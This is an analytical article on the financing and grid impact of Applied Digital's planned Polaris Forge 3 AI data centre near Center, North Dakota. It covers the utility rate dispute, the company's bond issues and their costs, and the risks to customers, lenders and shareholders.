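A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills, depending largely on where it joins the grid. North Dakota has an example of each. Ellendale has more wind power nearby than the lines can easily carry away, so a large user there absorbs electricity that would otherwise add to the congestion. Atlas Power's data centre near Williston used more power than the area produced, which strained the grid and contributed to higher costs. Center looks more like Ellendale because it has several power stations nearby. But the campus would be very large, and MISO's study found that it requires substantial upgrades.

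Montana-Dakota told legislators in July that large power users had brought its North Dakota customers $45.4 million in benefits over three years, or about $62 per customer. Dividing the total by $62 gives around 730,000 customers, in a state of about 800,000 people, so the $62 isn't a simple average. It may refer to a typical household, which uses far less power than a business, or to a single year. The total covers past years, when much of the gain came from surplus wind power at Ellendale, and isn't a forecast for Center.

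The utility is asking for a rate increase of 14.5%, worth $34.5 million a year. The claimed benefits of data centres to its customers average about $15 million a year, less than half of that. Beach (2026) reported in *North Dakota regulators approve short-term electric rate increase for MDU* that the commission approved a temporary increase in August of about $12.90 a month for a typical household. Travis Jacobson, a Montana-Dakota vice president, said the request had nothing to do with data centres and reflected higher labour and maintenance costs and investment in the network since 2022. That is plausible, particularly as the Center campus isn't yet using its main supply.

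Applied Digital must pay for Polaris Forge 3's electricity, whether it buys the power on the market or through other supply arrangements. This is the main protection for other customers, who wouldn't directly cover the cost if prices rose. However, a new buyer of this size may push up the regional market price that everyone's supplier pays.

The $110 million of grid work carries a different risk, because Applied Digital could fail before it has paid in full, leaving someone else to absorb the rest. Montana-Dakota normally requires customers of this kind to pay for new equipment before the utility builds it. It has asked the commission to waive that rule and let it recover the money from Applied Digital under separate agreements, with a return on its investment. Montana-Dakota says its other customers will "in no event" be responsible, and the agreement requires Applied Digital to provide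 financial security, though the public copy doesn't show how much.

The prices are also confidential, so outsiders can't check the utility's claim that the agreement will benefit all its North Dakota customers. The commission received an unredacted copy, so it can check the claim. This oversight is one advantage for the public if Montana-Dakota wins the dispute, because the commission doesn't regulate the rates that cooperatives charge.

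Some North Dakotans want more protection than this. In October John Pederson, a candidate for the commission, called for statewide oversight to keep households from paying the costs of data centres, according to Selvig (2026), in *ND PSC candidate calls for state oversight of data centers*. Mike Swartz, who lives within two miles of the Harwood site, accepted that North Dakota has surplus power and low prices now, but expected the surplus to be gone in three years if all the planned data centres are built. Harwood and Center alone would need about 710 MW between them, and a calculation of benefits based on past surpluses wouldn't account for that.

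## Whether the company can pay for the campus

Applied Digital earns far too little to build Polaris Forge 3 from its own income, so it needs lenders and outside investors. By early December 2026 it had announced no long-term financing for the campus, though it expected to arrange some in the first quarter of 2027. Lenders will probably provide the money, since the rent should be enough to repay them, but the cost of borrowing is less certain. In December the company sold bonds for Delta Forge 1, which has the same tenant as Polaris Forge 3, on much worse terms than it got in June for a building leased to CoreWeave.

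### How a lease becomes a loan

Applied Digital sets up a separate subsidiary for each project, and the subsidiary borrows the money. In November 2025, for example, a subsidiary called APLD ComputeCo offered senior secured notes for the first two AI buildings at Polaris Forge 1. These are bonds that rank ahead of other debts and give their holders a claim on specific assets. Applied Digital (2025) listed several protections for the buyers:

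- They have first claim on nearly everything the project companies own, including the buildings.
- They also have a claim on the shares in those companies, so after a default they could take over the whole project and keep it running.
- A reserve account holds money for debt payments in case the rent is late.
- Applied Digital guarantees completion, which means the parent company must add money if the project runs short before the buildings are finished.

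This structure keeps the campuses' debts mostly separate. If CoreWeave stopped paying rent at Polaris Forge 1, bondholders could seize those buildings but would normally have no claim on Polaris Forge 3. The completion guarantees weaken this separation because the parent has given them at three campuses and must honour them all from one pool of cash. A large cost overrun in Louisiana could use up money that Applied Digital needed in North Dakota.

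Applied Digital usually sells the bonds partway through construction and uses its own cash and short-term loans until then. In May 2026 it borrowed $300 million from lenders led by Goldman Sachs to continue work on the third AI building at Polaris Forge 1 (Applied Digital, 2026). The loan was for up to 364 days at 2.75 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight lending, and the company repaid it the next month by selling bonds. It also has a credit line for early work at any campus, with $430 million committed by July.

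### Four bond issues

| Priced | Project | Tenant | Amount | Interest rate | Sale price | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Polaris Forge 1, 250 MW | CoreWeave | $2.35 billion | 9.25% | 97% | 10.0% |
| March 2026 | Polaris Forge 2, 200 MW | Oracle, according to local reports | $2.15 billion | 6.75% | 98% | 7.2% |
| June 2026 | Polaris Forge 1, 150 MW | CoreWeave | $1.59 billion | 7.00% | 100% | 7.0% |
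| December 2026 | Delta Forge 1, 150 MW | Meta subsidiary | $1.49 billion | 8.50% | 95.6% | 9.6% |

The November price comes from Lowenstein Sandler, the company's law firm, and the March terms come from Applied Digital (2026). *Applied Digital prices $1.49B 8.500% secured notes* (secwatch.observer, 2026) gives the December terms. The December sale was due to close around the 11th.

The last column is calculated assuming each bond runs for five years. It is higher than the interest rate when Applied Digital sells bonds at a discount, as in December, when it agreed to take about $956 for every $1,000 it must repay.

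A better tenant may not be the only reason borrowing costs fell from November to March, since the June bonds depend on a CoreWeave lease and cost slightly less than the March debt. Lenders may have worried less about CoreWeave's credit by June, because CoreWeave had strengthened its backing for the older leases. According to its July results, Applied Digital had also signed a memorandum of understanding to transfer the new building's lease to a CoreWeave subsidiary if that subsidiary gets an investment-grade rating. Still, a CoreWeave lease doesn't guarantee cheap debt. In July, Galaxy paid 9.875% on $3.5 billion of bonds for its own CoreWeave campus, according to Scott (2026), in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Faces $10 Billion Financing Test*.

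Applied Digital's construction record explains little of the improvement. Its first AI building was already running when the company sold the November bonds, and it delivered no more capacity until 30 June, two weeks after the June sale closed. By December it had 250 MW running and a stronger tenant, but it had to pay much more.

The rise in December therefore probably has more to do with the market. Investors had become nervous about AI companies, and in late November CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 were reportedly yielding close to 18% (Scott, 2026, *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Signs Its Biggest Lease Ever*). However, lenders still accepted lower returns on some debt backed by income from Meta. On 3 December CoreWeave priced a $4.4 billion loan at a yield of about 7.4%, and Scott reports that the lenders were relying mainly on its contract with Meta. The buyers of the Delta Forge 1 bonds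 wanted about two percentage points more. They may have been charging for the risk that Applied Digital finishes late, though the two deals also differ in their collateral.

### How Polaris Forge 3 is funded so far

Applied Digital hasn't published a cost for Polaris Forge 3, but the costs of its other campuses suggest a range. Delta Forge 1, which has the same capacity, is a $3.6 billion project, according to Louisiana's economic development agency. Polaris Forge 3 would cost $4.5 billion at Polaris Forge 2's rate of $15 million per megawatt.

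The summary in *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* gives the same $3 billion cost for Polaris Forge 2 but calls it a 300 MW campus, or only $10 million per megawatt. That estimate is probably too low. The tenant leases 200 MW, so the 300 MW figure probably refers to utility power.

In July, Applied Digital described Polaris Forge 3 as under construction, but its results included no bonds or bridge loans for that campus. The October results showed heavy construction spending across the company. On 2 November Wes Cummins, the chief executive, said that roughly 800 MW still needed funding (Scott). The Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2 leases total 810 MW, so his figure almost certainly included all of Polaris Forge 3.

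Three weeks later Saidal Mohmand, the chief financial officer, said he expected the rest of the long-term borrowing for Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 to be in place by the end of March 2027, and Delta Forge 2's by the end of June. The December bonds cover one 150 MW building, or half of Delta Forge 1. That leaves 660 MW at the three campuses to finance, plus the 150 MW that Applied Digital leased in November.

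In the meantime, the company is probably paying for Polaris Forge 3 with its own cash, its credit line and money from outside investors. Selling the bonds in early 2027 would leave five to eight months before the first opening in August. Applied Digital followed a similar schedule for Polaris Forge 2, selling the bonds about nine months before that campus was due to open. But if investors stopped buying such bonds for a few months, the company would have to slow the work or find another way to pay its contractors.

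Lenders may also want regulators to approve the power supply first. If a hearing delayed that decision until the spring, the bond sale could be delayed too.

JPMorgan's credit analysts estimated in October that the three campuses needed about $9.7 billion of financing, including about $7.8 billion of debt (Scott). Polaris Forge 3's share, based on its megawatts, would be about $3.6 billion, with $2.9 billion from debt and $700 million from other sources.

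The December sale also revealed the tenant's identity. A subsidiary of Meta Platforms leases the Delta Forge 1 campus, according to a company filing cited in *Applied Digital proposes $1.49 billion of notes. The cash has not arrived* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). Applied Digital has said that the same customer leased Polaris Forge 3, so that tenant must also be Meta. This supports the company's description of the tenant's credit, but it doesn't establish whether Meta itself guarantees the rent.

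### What the interest would take from the rent

No bonds have been issued for Polaris Forge 3 yet, so this estimate is only an illustration. The March and June bond issues raised about $10.7 million per megawatt. At that rate, 300 MW would support about $3.2 billion of debt.

| | June's terms | December's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cash raised, before fees | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Amount to repay | $3.2 billion | $3.36 billion |
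| Average yearly rent | $500 million | $500 million |
| Property costs the tenant doesn't reimburse | $50 million | $50 million |
| Yearly interest | $225 million | $285 million |
| Left over each year | $225 million | $165 million |

Property costs are assumed to take the same share of rent as at the first Ellendale building, a little under 10%. The remaining money has to repay the debt and provide a return to everyone else who funded the campus. December's terms would reduce that remaining money by about $60 million a year, or more than a quarter.

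Lenders would be fairly safe on either set of terms. If all the rent left after property costs went to them, it would pay off the debt in about ten years at June's rate and about twelve at December's, both within the 15-year lease. This assumes that the rent averages $500 million from the start and that the company can replace the bonds at the same rate when they fall due.

Shareholders have less of a cushion. On CNBC on 18 November, Cummins said that customers' rents gave the company yields in the low double digits, while it borrowed at around 7% and kept the difference (Scott). That yield is about right for Polaris Forge 3. Rent after property costs would be $450 million a year, which is 12.5% of a $3.6 billion building or 10% of a $4.5 billion one. But three weeks later, Applied Digital borrowed at 9.6%. At that rate, the yield would exceed the cost of debt by nearly three percentage points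 for the cheaper building and by less than half a point for the more expensive one.

Some of the rent has to pay back the original cost of the building, so even a wide gap isn't all profit. A site with a 430 MW grid connection should still be valuable in the 2040s, but if the campus were worth nothing after 15 years, the rent would return about 9% a year on $3.6 billion and under 6% on $4.5 billion. Much of the shareholders' profit could therefore depend on what the campus earns after the base term, when Meta is free to leave.

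### Spending ahead of income

At the end of May, Applied Digital had $5.0 billion of debt and $4.2 billion of cash. It could freely spend only about $1.6 billion of that cash. Most of the rest was probably bond money reserved for particular projects. By 31 August the debt had risen to $6.4 billion (Scott).

The company spent $2.87 billion on buildings and equipment in the year to May, while its operations brought in $89.7 million. It spent another $2.07 billion in the next three months. At that pace, $1.6 billion would last a little over two months, so construction would soon stop without new financing or the restricted project money.

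Critics also point out that Applied Digital's interest expense is higher than the rent it collects. The company collected $65.8 million of base rent in the quarter to August. In November, Scott put that quarter's interest expense at $113.1 million, and in December at $77.4 million. The three bond issues then outstanding cost about $118 million a quarter in interest, so the November figure is closer to what the company owes. The $77.4 million figure may leave out interest that the company counts as a construction cost.

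This comparison makes the projects look worse than they are, because most of the buildings the bonds paid for weren't open yet. When Polaris Forge 1 and 2 are complete, their leases should bring in about $1.07 billion a year, more than twice the $474 million in annual interest on their bonds. The company's main problem is the next two years, when it must keep borrowing to finish buildings that aren't yet earning rent.

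The technology writer Ed Zitron went further on 4 December, arguing that Applied Digital needed to raise $10 billion to build data centres for CoreWeave and that both companies faced collapse if it could not. Scott replies that the $10 billion is mainly for the three campuses where JPMorgan identified Meta as the tenant. Meta would therefore still owe rent at Polaris Forge 3 once the campus opened, even if CoreWeave failed. But Zitron is right that the two companies are financially linked. CoreWeave pays the AI rent that Applied Digital collects today, and its failure could easily deter the lenders that Polaris Forge 3 needs.

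Scott adds the full $10 billion to the August debt and gets a total of more than $16 billion. JPMorgan expected only $7.8 billion of the new money to be debt, which would make the total about $14 billion, still more than twice what the company owed in August.

A late opening would make the campus harder to pay for, because interest on the bonds is due whether or not the campus is earning rent. On December's terms, interest on Polaris Forge 3 would be about $24 million a month, so a six-month delay would cost over $140 million in interest alone. The reserve account could cover some of that, but the completion guarantee could leave Applied Digital to pay the rest.

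### Repaying the bonds before the lease ends

The leases last about 15 years, but the bonds mature after about five. Applied Digital must repay $2.35 billion in 2030 and $5.23 billion in 2031, and it will almost certainly have to borrow again to do so.

Five-year bonds for Polaris Forge 3 sold in early 2027 would fall due in early 2032, when the campus would have been fully open for a little over three years. Even if the company had used all its leftover rent to reduce the debt, it would still owe roughly $2.4 billion on June's terms or $2.7 billion on December's.

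Refinancing that debt should be easier than raising it the first time. The building would be finished, so new lenders wouldn't face construction risk, and Meta would still owe about $5.5 billion over the remaining 11 years or so of the base term. Applied Digital might therefore get a lower rate. But the bonds could fall due when credit is scarce or lenders have lost confidence in AI data centres. Each additional percentage point of interest would cost about $25 million a year, and the rent wouldn't rise to cover it because the lease has already set it.

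### The part that bonds don't cover

JPMorgan's estimate implies that Polaris Forge 3 also needs about $700 million from sources other than debt. If construction costs $4.5 billion and bonds raise $3.2 billion, the gap would be $1.3 billion, some of which the company may already have spent.

Selling new shares at recent prices would substantially dilute existing shareholders. Raising $700 million at the 4 December close of $14.49 would increase the number of shares by about 16%. In the year to May, Applied Digital raised only $196 million from common stock, compared with nearly $5 billion from borrowing.

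The company has raised much more by selling outside investors a stake in the subsidiary that holds its AI campuses. It valued that stake at $1.96 billion in its accounts at the end of May. The investors hold preferred units, which normally receive dividends before ordinary shareholders do. Preferred dividends came to $60.1 million in the quarter to August (Scott), or about 12% a year if they were all on that stake.

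Applied Digital paid those dividends "in kind", increasing the investors' holding instead of paying them cash. This helps while the company is short of money, but it gives those investors a larger claim ahead of ordinary shareholders. If Polaris Forge 3 needed $700 million of this funding at 12%, the dividends would be about $84 million a year, roughly half of the rent that would be left on December's terms.
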